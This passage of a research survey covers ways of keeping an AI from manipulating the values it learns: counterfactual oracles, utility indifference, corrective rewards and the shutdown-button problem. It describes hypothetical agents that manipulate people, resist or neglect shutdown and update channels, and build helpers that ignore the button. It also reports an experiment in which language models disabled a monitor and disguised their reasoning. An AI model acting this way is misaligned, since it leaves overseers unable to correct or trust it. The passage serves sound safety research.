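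The counterfactual definition in the previous section screens out far more of the AI's influence than the oracle design does, because it imagines the AI following its default policy from the start. But that world never happens unless the AI really does follow the default, so somebody has to estimate what people would have said in it. The oracle design gets real data, because erasures do occur from time to time and the office can observe what happens after them.

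### Prediction without a reward

Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a system that predicts the next item in a sequence would be enough. Whenever an erasure occurs, a marker is added to the system's record. At every step, the system predicts what it would observe next if the marker were there. If no information leaks out, the system's prediction doesn't affect the probability of the next observation given an erasure.

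Armstrong thinks such a prediction is easier to interpret than an ordinary one because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A predictor that takes its own influence into account has to find a prediction that comes true once people have read it, and outsiders may have little idea which prediction that will be. Users can also compare the two kinds of prediction. For the company above, the answers are 6 and 10.5, and the gap gives some idea of how manipulative a prediction could be.

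The same method extends to an AI that takes actions. The designer picks a route of influence that the AI should ignore, and the AI calculates as though its default action had determined what happens along that route. In the housing example, the route is the campaign's effect on what residents mean by "fair", and the default is no campaign. A campaign would then use resources and gain the AI nothing, so the AI doesn't run one. Armstrong describes this as essentially the same construction as the counterfactual agent's.

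Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms. An erased episode is a training example, and the survey result is its label. The oracle does not influence the label, and it keeps learning for as long as people use it, so it can adjust when residents' opinions change.

Developers normally collect training data before deploying a system, and the world may have changed by the time they deploy it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes choosing the training cases at random after the system has produced its output. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't tell them from the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases should carry over to the others. He thinks this would be overkill for most present purposes, but finds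 it reassuring that there is a very robust method that needs fairly few resources.

This guarantee applies to what the system sees before it answers, but what happens afterward can still differ depending on whether anyone reads the answer. The company network gave the same predictions whether or not anyone was going to read them, but they were accurate only when nobody did.

### What the office can ask, and how often

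The automated system can score an answer only if it can find out the truth without anyone using the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, if the office asks what residents will think of the lottery after living with it for a year, it has to run the lottery after an erasure, without having seen the forecast.

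The office can't score answers to "Is the lottery fair?" until it chooses a measure of usage. It could choose an expensive one, such as what residents say after a month of discussion, because it would need to organise the discussion only after an erasure. If the chance of erasure is 1 per cent, it would do this for about one question in a hundred. The office can also ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores.

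For questions that don't fit this format, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which picks from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. People read the answer and act on it before they score it. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most promising, fund both the oracle's choice and one chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The answer can still affect the outcome, so Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using this design where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, as when a forecast determines whether 30 or 70 per cent of residents call the lottery fair.

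#### Asking again after an erasure

If an answer is erased, the office may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. The design fails if the first oracle predicts this. Its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected share if its own answer is erased, and that now includes the effect of the second oracle's answer. The office wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected share if nobody reads either answer.

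Armstrong announced the design in a post titled *Oracle paper*, where one reader asked why the oracle shouldn't assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that it would then base its answers on an extremely unlikely world. If the chance of an erasure is 1 per cent, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion, and by then the frustrated users might be behaving very strangely. He would rather make erasures less frequent than let people ask again.

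Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that users would show such restraint. They expect people to want all their questions answered, and to repeat or rephrase a question until they get an answer. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer. For example, a forecast of how many residents will oppose the lottery largely reveals the forecast of how many will support it.

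#### Several oracles at once

Even if nobody asks twice, someone else may have their own oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own prediction, but it takes into account that people will see the other's.

Suppose two oracles predict the company's profit in the company experiment, where it would have earned 6, and the market reacts to either prediction as it did to the single one. If one oracle publishes 6, the other's best answer is 7.8. The best answer to 7.8 is 8.88, the best answer to that is 9.53, and so on, approaching 10.5. Neither oracle is trying to influence the company, but together they arrive at the self-confirming prediction that erasure was supposed to rule out. Oracles that reason alike might even coordinate without any causal contact.

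If both oracles used the same random device, their answers would disappear together and each would learn to predict 6. A commenter on Dai's post points out that independent developers may not coordinate in this way. Coordinating all the chatbots and recommender systems that residents use would be harder still.

Rubi and Johannes consider other imagined worlds. If the oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, people there may just build another. A world in which nobody can build oracles avoids this, but it's very different from ours. No one knows how to train a system on it either, since no random draw can produce an example. They also suggest imagining that a much simpler oracle with fixed predictions replaces the first. The housing office could use last year's survey result as the simple oracle's answer. Residents in the imagined world would still hear a forecast, but the real oracle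 would have no control over it.

#### Learning from one answer in a hundred

With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the office has to ask about a million questions to get 10,000 training examples, and each example is complete only when the survey results come in. Rubi and Johannes note that this is slow and expensive, and that the oracle can't learn from most of what happens. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave the office without an answer more often.

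Developers could save a lot of time by training the oracle on old surveys first and using erasures only to keep it up to date. However, the old surveys don't include cases where the oracle's answer could have affected the outcome, so they don't test how it behaves in those cases.

### Whether training produces the intended oracle

The argument so far has been about an oracle that maximises exactly the reward in the formula, but training might produce something else. A reader of *Oracle paper* worried about an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message, because someone would eventually read it and let the oracle out. Armstrong answered that the reward is *episodic*: it covers only what happens within a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the message. Since the developers choose the reward, they can make it episodic.

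Dai lists as a remaining problem that a model trained on an episodic reward might still pursue something that extends beyond the episode. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the score comes from a physical system, which the oracle could try to tamper with. Dai replied at first that the intended model would try to reduce the real difference between its answer and the label, not the number that the grading system outputs. A model that tries to reduce that number behaves the same way in training unless it gets an opportunity to tamper.

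Dai then noticed that the intended model could still try to change the label. The office would need a model that tries to be accurate while ignoring its influence on the survey, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Some learning algorithms are more likely than others to make training go wrong in this way. Another commenter described one that keeps a model unchanged after each success and replaces all its parameters with random ones after each failure. The algorithm uses only the result of the current episode, but a model lasts only until its first failure, so it can last longer by making later questions easier.

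Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts parameters step by step to reduce the current error. It should therefore move away from a model that sacrifices accuracy now for an advantage later. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly. Others in the thread thought that models with longer-term goals might be simpler, and that training could find them for that reason. Nobody had an experiment to settle the matter.

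Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. An oracle can answer questions about an imagined world without being consequence-blind. Their example is a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who knows the question is about fiction but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle asked to predict a survey taken after an erasure could choose its figure for the effect on the real housing office.

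Erasure training penalises this whenever it makes the figure less accurate, so the risk is greatest where the oracle can slant an answer with little loss of accuracy. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world, but they think this is much harder to build. It might have to be unaware even that machines can make predictions. They conclude that full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to train for it.

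A well-trained oracle could also be misled by other people. Dai points out that it may predict a hostile agent gaining control of its training signal. If a property developer were going to rig the December survey, an accurate oracle would forecast the rigged result, and the office would mistake it for the residents' opinion.

### Predictors that forecast their own effects

More recent work tries to remove the motive through training, without having to hide answers. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme aims to build an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. An early description, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), includes questions that assume the AI's output has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately.

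But if that assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer might look valid. An erasure avoids this problem because it actually happens sometimes. The 2025 proposal adds a second copy of the AI, which checks whether showing the answer to people could cause harm but doesn't alter the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design. A "Predictor" learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training may reward, penalise or select it for the consequences of its answers. It may still forecast those consequences. It treats a published answer as an intervention, something set from outside, and can predict what would follow from publishing an answer of 30, 40 or 70 per cent.

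The design also suits value terms defined by usage. It would record "the lottery is fair" as something a particular resident said at a particular time, unless a measurement or proof supported it. Whether a resident said this is a matter of fact even if fairness isn't, so the Predictor can learn about usage without settling any moral question.

Because the Predictor can take publication into account, the office could ask for a forecast that stays true after residents have read it. In the lottery example, both 30 and 70 per cent qualify. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software rather than to a hidden preference inside the Predictor. The software follows explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm.

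The probability of training a dangerous Predictor is provably at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. The second is how much training could increase that share by accident. The two quantities may both be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training gives no direct signal to do so. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't rest on measurements of a trained system. The result also covers only one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't address several oracles reacting to one another.

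The design also does not undo earlier influence. If the office publishes a forecast and residents change how they use "fair" in response, their new statements may go into the data for the next Predictor. That Predictor will learn the changed usage, even though it had no incentive to cause the change.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. Whoever asks will read the answer, so if their reaction affects the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, but tries to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-confirming answers. A mathematical rule determines what the oracle reports, which is the smallest set of values that remains correct however people narrow it down and act on it.

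If the oracle has to report an interval, its answer can often be found by repeating one calculation. The first number is what would happen without an answer. Each later number is what would happen if people read the one before it, and the interval runs from the first number to the one where the sequence settles. This holds if the reaction changes smoothly, never falls as the announced figure rises, and doesn't become more extreme when people hear a range instead of a single number. For the company that would have earned 6, the oracle would report 6 to 10.5, which includes both the counterfactual answer and the self-confirming one.

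The rule gives 30 to 40 per cent for the lottery, assuming that residents react to a range below 50 per cent as they would to any single figure below 50. This range excludes the self-confirming answer of 70 per cent because the process starts at 40 and moves down. Heitzig also describes a wider version that includes every self-confirming answer, which here would run from 30 to 70.

The narrower interval would help an office plan for the year ahead, since it shows that the lottery will lack majority support whether or not residents hear the forecast. But the 30 at its lower end results partly from publishing the forecast. If the office wants "fair" to mean what residents would have meant without the oracle's answer, it still needs the 40.

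## Compensating the AI when its values are updated

Counterfactual definitions and erasure events both prevent the AI from changing the meaning of "fair". Compensation lets the AI change the meaning but removes any gain from doing so. Armstrong came to this design through a problem he called "Cake or Death", in which an agent that is supposed to learn its values prefers not to ask about them.

### Cake or Death

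In the version described earlier, the agent could make one cake or cause three deaths, and it knew its programmer would say "cake" if asked. In the simplest version, from *Cake, or death!*, it doesn't know what its programmer will say. It gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to make the cake or cause the deaths, so asking is worth 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

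The mistake is that the agent judges its later actions by the values it has now. If the programmer says "cake", the cake should count as 1, and if the programmer says "death", the deaths should count as 3. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks. Armstrong warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing, because they only have to make a small change in the formula, replacing the probability that a value is correct in a particular world with its probability given the agent's evidence and action.

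The corrected formula doesn't help in the earlier version, where the agent already knows the answer. Not asking is still worth 1.5, and asking is worth only 1. If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, it would have the opposite problem and would give up some utility to get the programmer to say "cake".

### Values that the agent can't push

Armstrong's first remedy was a condition that he called *conservation of expected ethics*:

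𝔼[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function, and a is any action, including doing nothing. The left-hand side is the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to C(u) after taking a. Asking a question may still move that probability from one half to 0 or 1, as long as the agent can't tell in advance which way it will go. The same rule holds for ordinary beliefs, which is why the housing AI couldn't expect the focus group to raise the AI's own probability for "by need".

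A comment under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* (2014) gives an example of breaking the rule. A child knows his mother would say it's wrong to take a cookie, but he doesn't consider it wrong until she has said so, so he takes the cookie without asking. If he followed the rule, he would consider it wrong as soon as he knew what she would say. Likewise, the agent in Cake or Death would value cake as soon as it could predict the answer, and would gain nothing by not asking.

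The post then shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent has one attempt at making either a cake or a death. One of the two tasks always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in ten, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It picks at random, so it succeeds with probability 0.55, and it gives either result a weight of one half, so its expected utility is 0.275. Then someone it trusts says that the right value is the one whose task is harder. The condition still holds, because cake and death are still equally likely to be right, but the agent can no longer expect more than 0.1, so it would have preferred to avoid or silence the speaker.

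The remark does change what each value's probability would be if the agent knew which task was hard. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact h:

𝔼[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that met this condition and knew what the speaker would say would already be acting on it, so it would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

Armstrong stated the condition but had no method for building an agent that met it. One idea was to start with rough probabilities for values and facts and then adjust them until all the equations held. He didn't know whether this would work in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. He also suspected that "any fact" might be too strong a requirement to be useful.

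An agent that met the condition might still do terrible things. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an agent that learns its values by asking people questions and thinks two values equally likely. It could build a robot that rewires people's brains at random to give one answer or the other, or it could predict each person's answer and rewire them to give the opposite one. Both plans meet the condition because neither changes the average of the values the agent expects to learn.

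In the discussion under *Proper value learning through indifference*, which Armstrong posted in 2014, one commenter argued that ordinary probabilistic reasoning already solves the problem of manipulated answers. An AI that modeled people's preferences as a cause of what they say would know that an answer it had forced out of someone was poor evidence of what they wanted. Armstrong replied that someone would still have to define what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated". Another commenter defended using something simpler, because developers of an early AI may be able to point to an input they control, such as a survey result, long before they can define a fact about people that the AI can't affect. The AI can affect such an input, so the developers need another way to remove its motive for doing so.

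### Making an AI indifferent to an event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed a tool for this. It describes an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator in case the AI turns against people. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person before doing anything suspicious. But if the AI valued being blown up as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to do this, because the extra step would only make its plan more likely to fail.

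To achieve this, the designers choose a random event X, such as the result of a quantum measurement, and let it decide whether the explosives go off. They then change the AI's utility in every world w where X happens:

u′(w) = u(w) − 𝔼(u | h, X) + 𝔼(u | h, not X)

Here h is the history up to X. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 10 if it carries on and 1 if it is blown up. The formula adds 9 to the utility of every world in which it is blown up, so the expected utility is 10 either way. The designers don't have to understand what u contains, because adding the same number to all those worlds leaves their ranking unchanged. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X don't depend on how likely X is, so the designers can make X almost certain without giving the AI a reason to prevent it.

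A quantum measurement suits this purpose because the probabilities of its outcomes stay fixed. If the AI could work out beforehand that X was certain to happen, the last term would be its average utility over a set of worlds with probability zero, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

Designers could instead try to convince the AI that the explosives will never go off. Armstrong thinks this belief would be hard to specify, and he worries about what else a very capable AI might infer from a false belief. Changing the AI's utility makes it behave the same way while keeping its beliefs accurate, as with the oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answer.

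### The price of a change of values

Armstrong extended the idea from explosions to changes of values in *Proper value learning through indifference*, which begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If somebody else gives the foundation £9, the donor can give the £10 to Oxfam instead and lose nothing, since £9 plus a tenth of £10 is still £10. Similarly, to agree to become a mass murderer, Gandhi would need compensation for the whole difference the change would make, as judged by his present values.

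An AI's designers can compensate it in utility for a change to its values. Armstrong first tried compensating the agent for the loss as measured by its old utility function, u, but this didn't quite work. Suppose the new function, v, is u − 10. The agent would behave exactly as before, so there would be no loss in u to compensate. But its utility would end up 10 points lower, so it would resist the change. If v were u + 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 points to bring the change about.

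The corrected formula, which Armstrong also uses in the 2015 paper, subtracts what the agent expects to score by the new function. When a signal tells the agent to switch from u to v, its overall utility U, which had been u + C, becomes

U = v − 𝔼(v | u→v) + 𝔼(u | u→u) + C

- v is the new utility function, and the only part that the agent can still affect after the switch.
- 𝔼(v | u→v) is what the agent expects to score by v once it has switched. Subtracting it means that an easy new goal is no better than a hard one.
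- 𝔼(u | u→u) is what the agent would have expected to score by u if it had never switched. Adding it pays the agent for the goal it gives up.
- C is the sum of the corrections from any earlier switches.

The third term is about something that hardly ever happens, since the agent switches whenever the signal arrives. To give the term a clear meaning, Armstrong passes the signal through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently (1 in 10¹⁰⁰ in the 2014 post). The agent can then calculate its expected score given that the signal is blocked. This is an ordinary conditional expectation, even though in practice nobody will ever see the signal blocked.

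### Why the agent gains nothing from the switch

Armstrong's theorem states that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the switch and purely to maximise v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or blocking the switch. The agent's possible scores must be bounded, or the corrections might be infinite.

The second half of the theorem holds because everything in the formula except v is fixed after the switch, so the agent does best by maximising v.

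Before the switch, the agent expects v − 𝔼(v | u→v) to come to zero on average, whatever v is. That leaves 𝔼(u | u→u), plus a constant. So the agent tries to do as well as it can by u, on the assumption that the signal will be blocked. Armstrong proves three lemmas that spell this out:

1. If the agent can choose whether to become a maximiser of v or of some third function w, at no cost to u, it doesn't care which. The new function's expected score cancels out in both cases.
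2. If the agent can do something now that will make v easier to satisfy later, it gains nothing by doing so. The action raises v and 𝔼(v | u→v) by the same amount.
3. The agent doesn't hurry to satisfy u before the switch. If it can gain a now or b later, it picks whichever is larger, even if it knows that it will have new values by then and won't collect b.

The third result is strange. Suppose an AI that allocates flats by need can spend its money housing 10 families in urgent need today or save it for a building that will house 15 in January. It knows that a December survey will switch it to allocating by waiting time. It still saves the money, and in January it fills the building with the families who have waited longest, whether or not their need is urgent.

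A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that Armstrong's agent behaves just as an AI would if it were almost certain that the switch would never happen, and asked why not simply give it that belief. Armstrong answered that his agent has no false beliefs. It knows the switch is coming but can't gain anything by using that knowledge. The commenter was right about the behaviour, and the AI's knowledge doesn't help the 15 families. But the housing office can ask this AI how likely the switch is and get a sensible answer.

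Armstrong acknowledged in the same discussion that he had accepted a weaker condition than conservation of expected ethics. An agent that met the stronger condition would start acting on its new values as soon as it could predict them, whereas a compensated agent waits for the signal.

### The housing AI under compensation

The housing AI now starts with "by need" as its meaning of "fair", and can score 4 by that standard. If the December survey favours "by waiting time", the AI switches and can score 9. The formula subtracts the 9 the AI expects by the new standard and adds the 4 it would have expected by the old one, so its utility is 9 − 9 + 4 = 4.

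If the AI campaigns first, the 0.5 that this costs lowers its score by either standard. It enters the calculation three times, but two of these cancel:

| | If residents mean "by need" | If residents mean "by waiting time" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 4 | 9 − 9 + 4 = 4 | 4.0 |
| Campaign | 3.5 | 8.5 − 8.5 + 3.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

The campaign still raises the chance of "by waiting time" from 0.2 to 0.9, but this no longer matters to the AI, because both columns are the same. Campaigning now only has a cost, so the AI doesn't do it. It also wouldn't campaign to stop residents from changing their minds, even if waiting time were so hard to satisfy that it could score only 1. Its utility after a switch would still be 1 − 1 + 4 = 4.

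The compensated AI still has a reason to pursue its new goal well, because the correction of −5 is fixed at the switch, before the AI allocates any flats. If it did a poor job and scored only 6 by waiting time, its utility would be 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 4.

The constant C matters if residents change their minds again. Suppose they return to "by need" the following year, when the same scores are available. The AI's utility becomes 4 − 4 + 9 − 5 = 4, where the −5 is left over from the first switch. Without the −5, the AI's utility would be 9, and it could raise its utility by getting residents to switch back and forth between the two meanings.

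Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* compares the two kinds of agent by plotting expected utility against the probability that one value is correct. For the housing AI, let p be the probability that "by waiting time" is correct. Under plain deference, expected utility is 4 + 5p, so the AI gains by raising p. Under compensation, it stays at 4 whatever p is, so the AI gains nothing by changing p, but it also has no reason of its own to find out what residents mean.

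### Later versions of the correction

Armstrong and O'Rourke restated the design in 2017 for agents that maximise reward, and called the correction a *corrective reward*. An agent that changes from reward function R to R′ receives, immediately after the change, a single extra reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could expect from then on, as measured by R, if it followed the best policy for R. V(R′) is what it expects, as measured by R′, from the policy it will actually follow. This C is the correction for one switch, not the running total in the earlier formula. Before the change, the agent expects V(R′) + V*(R) − V(R′), which equals V*(R), so it behaves as a pure R-maximiser until then. This version doesn't need a signal that might be blocked, because V*(R) comes directly from the agent's model of the world. The same correction would stop the wristband robot from handing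 out extra wristbands to sell more drinks.

Some learning algorithms need a compensating correction even when people change only the agent's behaviour, not its reward. Sarsa, a common trial-and-error algorithm, rates an action partly by the next action the agent actually takes. If people override that next action, the rating changes too, and the agent may learn to avoid situations in which they step in. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a correction that makes Sarsa learn as though the old behaviour had continued. Q-learning doesn't need one, because it rates an action as though the best available action would follow.

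A weakness of corrective rewards is that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the whole of V(R′), so that the agent keeps a small share of its new reward and has a reason to leave the mechanism alone. If the housing AI kept 1 per cent, it would have 4.09 after a switch instead of 4. It would then also gain 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 from a campaign, before costs. A campaign costing 0.5 would still leave it worse off, but one costing less than 0.063 would again leave it better off.

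Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route to a similar result. Hudson thinks that earlier designs with a cancelling term run into trouble when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. The new design lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, and then rewards it as follows:

reward = (long-run score by the original goal if the agent took this action and refused updates) + δ if it accepts updates

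The small bonus δ is the only difference between accepting and refusing, so the agent accepts. It maximizes only the reward for its current action, but that reward is a forecast of how well the original goal would do in the long run. With δ = 0.1, the housing AI would get 4.1 for accepting the survey result without campaigning and 3.6 for accepting it after a campaign. Campaigning to influence the survey would lower its reward by 0.5 for no benefit, since it could have kept its old meaning of "fair" without that loss.

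Hudson proves that the new goal performs as well as the original until the first update request, provided the original goal assigns no value to its own survival. The agent has to learn what would happen if it refused, so Hudson suggests that during training a choice to accept should take effect only some of the time, with a probability that falls as training goes on. The resulting refusals serve the same purpose as Armstrong's blocked signal, but they happen often enough for the agent to learn from them.

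Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned the models in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in about 90 per cent of cases, as expected, since the transformation doesn't repair a bad goal. The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of such a goal, but Hudson hasn't yet trained a model to have one.

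### Letting actual usage decide

Compensation works for any change of values, so the housing office has to specify which event triggers a change. For example, the AI could switch whenever most residents choose a different meaning of "fair" in the December survey, which would make the survey result the update signal. Armstrong's formula doesn't determine whether this rule is sensible. If the survey is badly worded, the AI will accept a bad update as readily as a good one.

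One commenter worried that a compensated AI would also let a saboteur change its values. Armstrong answered that the AI is indifferent only to changes that trigger the correction, and should resist all others. So the office has to draw an accurate line between legitimate and fake surveys.

The three designs give the housing AI different incentives:

| | Usage that determines "fair" | No campaign | Campaign |
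|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deference | What residents actually say | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Counterfactual definition | What they would have said without a campaign | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Compensation | What residents actually say | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The compensated AI's expected score is 4.0 instead of 5.0, but this doesn't make the residents' service worse. If they choose waiting time, they still get the allocation that would score 9 by that standard, because the correction changes only how the AI's own score is calculated.

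A compensated AI can read the survey, whereas an AI with a counterfactual definition has to work out what residents would have said in a situation that may never occur. But the compensated AI has to estimate how well it will do under the new meaning and how well it would have done under the old one. Armstrong notes that this can also be difficult, because logic has unsolved problems about systems that reason about their own reliability.

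The designs also differ when residents deliberately change the meaning of "fair". An AI with a counterfactual definition may disregard a December vote for a new meaning. If the office has made such a vote an update signal, a compensated AI adopts the result, even if a newspaper or a property developer persuaded residents to change their opinion.

The AI's accidental influence also counts. In *Learning desiderata*, Armstrong separates three aims: the agent should want to learn, not bias what it learns, and not harm the world by learning. He equates the second with conservation of expected ethics and says indifference achieves only the third. The app that makes residents fonder of queues shows how a compensated AI can fail the second aim without trying to manipulate anyone. The app adds 2 to the AI's score under either meaning, so the AI expects 6 with it and 4 without it, and introduces it.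 An AI with a counterfactual definition would also introduce the app, but would keep allocating flats by need. The compensated AI switches to allocating them by waiting time if the app changes enough minds.

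## What a compensated AI still fails to protect

Compensation makes the AI's expected utility the same whatever residents come to mean by "fair". This removes its reason to push them towards a new meaning, but also its reason to protect anything that would matter only if they adopted one.

### Changing usage as a by-product

As the queue app showed, a compensated AI will change usage if it gains something else by doing so, even if the gain is tiny. Suppose the neighbourhood meetings also turn up missing application forms, so that the campaign adds 0.1 by either standard instead of costing 0.5. The AI then expects 4.1 with the campaign and 4.0 without it, so it campaigns. This raises the chance that residents end up meaning "by waiting time" from 0.2 to 0.9.

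An AI with a counterfactual definition would pass up such a small gain if it needed an honest survey to learn what the answer would have been without its influence. The compensated AI gives no weight to the seventy-point shift.

The office could add a penalty for shifting usage. Here 0.002 per percentage point would be enough, because the penalty for the whole shift would then be 0.14. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) distrust such penalties in *Corrigibility*. They argue that an agent that gains from deceiving people will look for kinds of deception that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, and they compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. The objection is weaker here, since the compensated AI wants the forms and not the shift. It would still prefer a form of influence that the office had forgotten to count, if that got it the forms with the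 smallest loss. The office would also have to choose a baseline for measuring the shift.

### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study the simplest correction, a button that shuts the AI down. The AI acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It should meet five requirements:

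1. It shuts down if they press the button.
2. It doesn't try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. Any helpers or successors it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Giving the AI one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutdown, U_S, isn't enough. If shutting down scores too low, the AI will try to keep the button from being pressed. If it scores too high, the AI will try to get itself shut down, and might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press the button.

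The paper therefore adds a correction, f, to the shutdown score. For a first action a,

f(a) = 𝔼(U_N | not pressed, a) − 𝔼(U_S | pressed, a)

This has the same form and effect as the compensation formula for a change of values, with U_N as the old goal and U_S as the new one. Before the AI learns about the button, it chooses its action entirely by how high U_N will be if nobody presses the button.

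The AI shuts down if the programmers press the button, and it won't give anything up merely to change the chance of a press. But U_S has no effect on the AI's first decision, so the AI has no incentive to do anything in advance to make a shutdown go well.

### Helpers that don't obey

In the paper's example, an AI starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button takes slightly more effort to write. Suppose that effort lowers the AI's score on its normal goal by 0.01, and machines that keep running after a shutdown lower its score on the shutdown goal by 1,000.

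| | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that stop | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines that keep running | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The AI builds the machines that keep running, because the correction makes up for the whole loss of 1,000 and adds the 0.01 that the AI saved. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss.

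The housing AI might write a program to allocate flats in an outlying district. If connecting that program to the December survey took any effort, the AI would leave it unconnected. After a switch to "by waiting time", the AI would want the program to follow the new meaning, but might no longer be able to change the program.

This is hard to repair because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An AI that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button can't also put effort into something that has no value under U_N. The paper leaves open how much effort a corrigible AI should be willing to make. Requiring unlimited effort would also be a bad answer, since the AI might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

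The article on utility indifference in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, applies an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein to an AI that can rewrite its own code. The article attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the second utility function. If the AI makes several decisions in a row, it may disapprove of the different corrections its later selves will use, which makes its decisions inconsistent over time. If the designers instead build the later corrections into its utility function, the AI expects a larger correction whenever it damages its own ability to shut down, so it has no reason to keep the shutdown function when it rewrites itself.

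### Neglecting the channel

An AI can also stay as it is and let the equipment that delivers updates decay. Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI may dismantle its off-button if it needs the raw materials, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

For the housing AI, the equipment might be a server that will receive the survey results. Suppose the AI can gain 0.01 by wiping the server and using it for something else. It will then never receive an update, and will score 4.01 by its present meaning. If it leaves the server alone, it expects 4.0 whether or not an update arrives. Because it is indifferent to updates, it wipes the server to gain the extra 0.01.

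This lack of protection matters more for usage than for a shutdown button, which the programmers can test quickly. The channel for usage includes the survey, the people who fill it in, and whatever lets them discuss the question beforehand. If the AI closed a community hall to save on heating, residents might never have the conversation that would have changed their minds.

### Giving up later value

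The formula has the same effect on anything the AI will need for its new goal. Suppose that in November the AI can gain 0.01 by throwing out the records of how long each family has waited. This would lower the best score it could reach by waiting time from 9 to 2. If residents choose "by waiting time" in December, its utility will be 2 − 2 + 4.01 = 4.01 if it threw out the records and 9 − 9 + 4 = 4 if it kept them. So it throws them out, and the residents get a poor allocation by the standard they have just chosen.

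Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that Armstrong's version of indifference, which relies on a random event that might block the signal, avoids the failure they prove for their own version. Yet in a separate paper from the same workshop, Armstrong writes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this a feature, because indifference requires it, though possibly an undesirable one. He adds in a footnote that the agent might not maintain its updating equipment, or might create subagents that lack it. He suggests in the main text that a small tweak could help, but doesn't say what it would be.

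The formula supports the more pessimistic reading. Armstrong's proof that the AI gains nothing by making its new goal easier to satisfy also shows that it loses nothing by making that goal harder. The random event doesn't change this, because the AI still subtracts whatever it expects to score at the moment of the switch.

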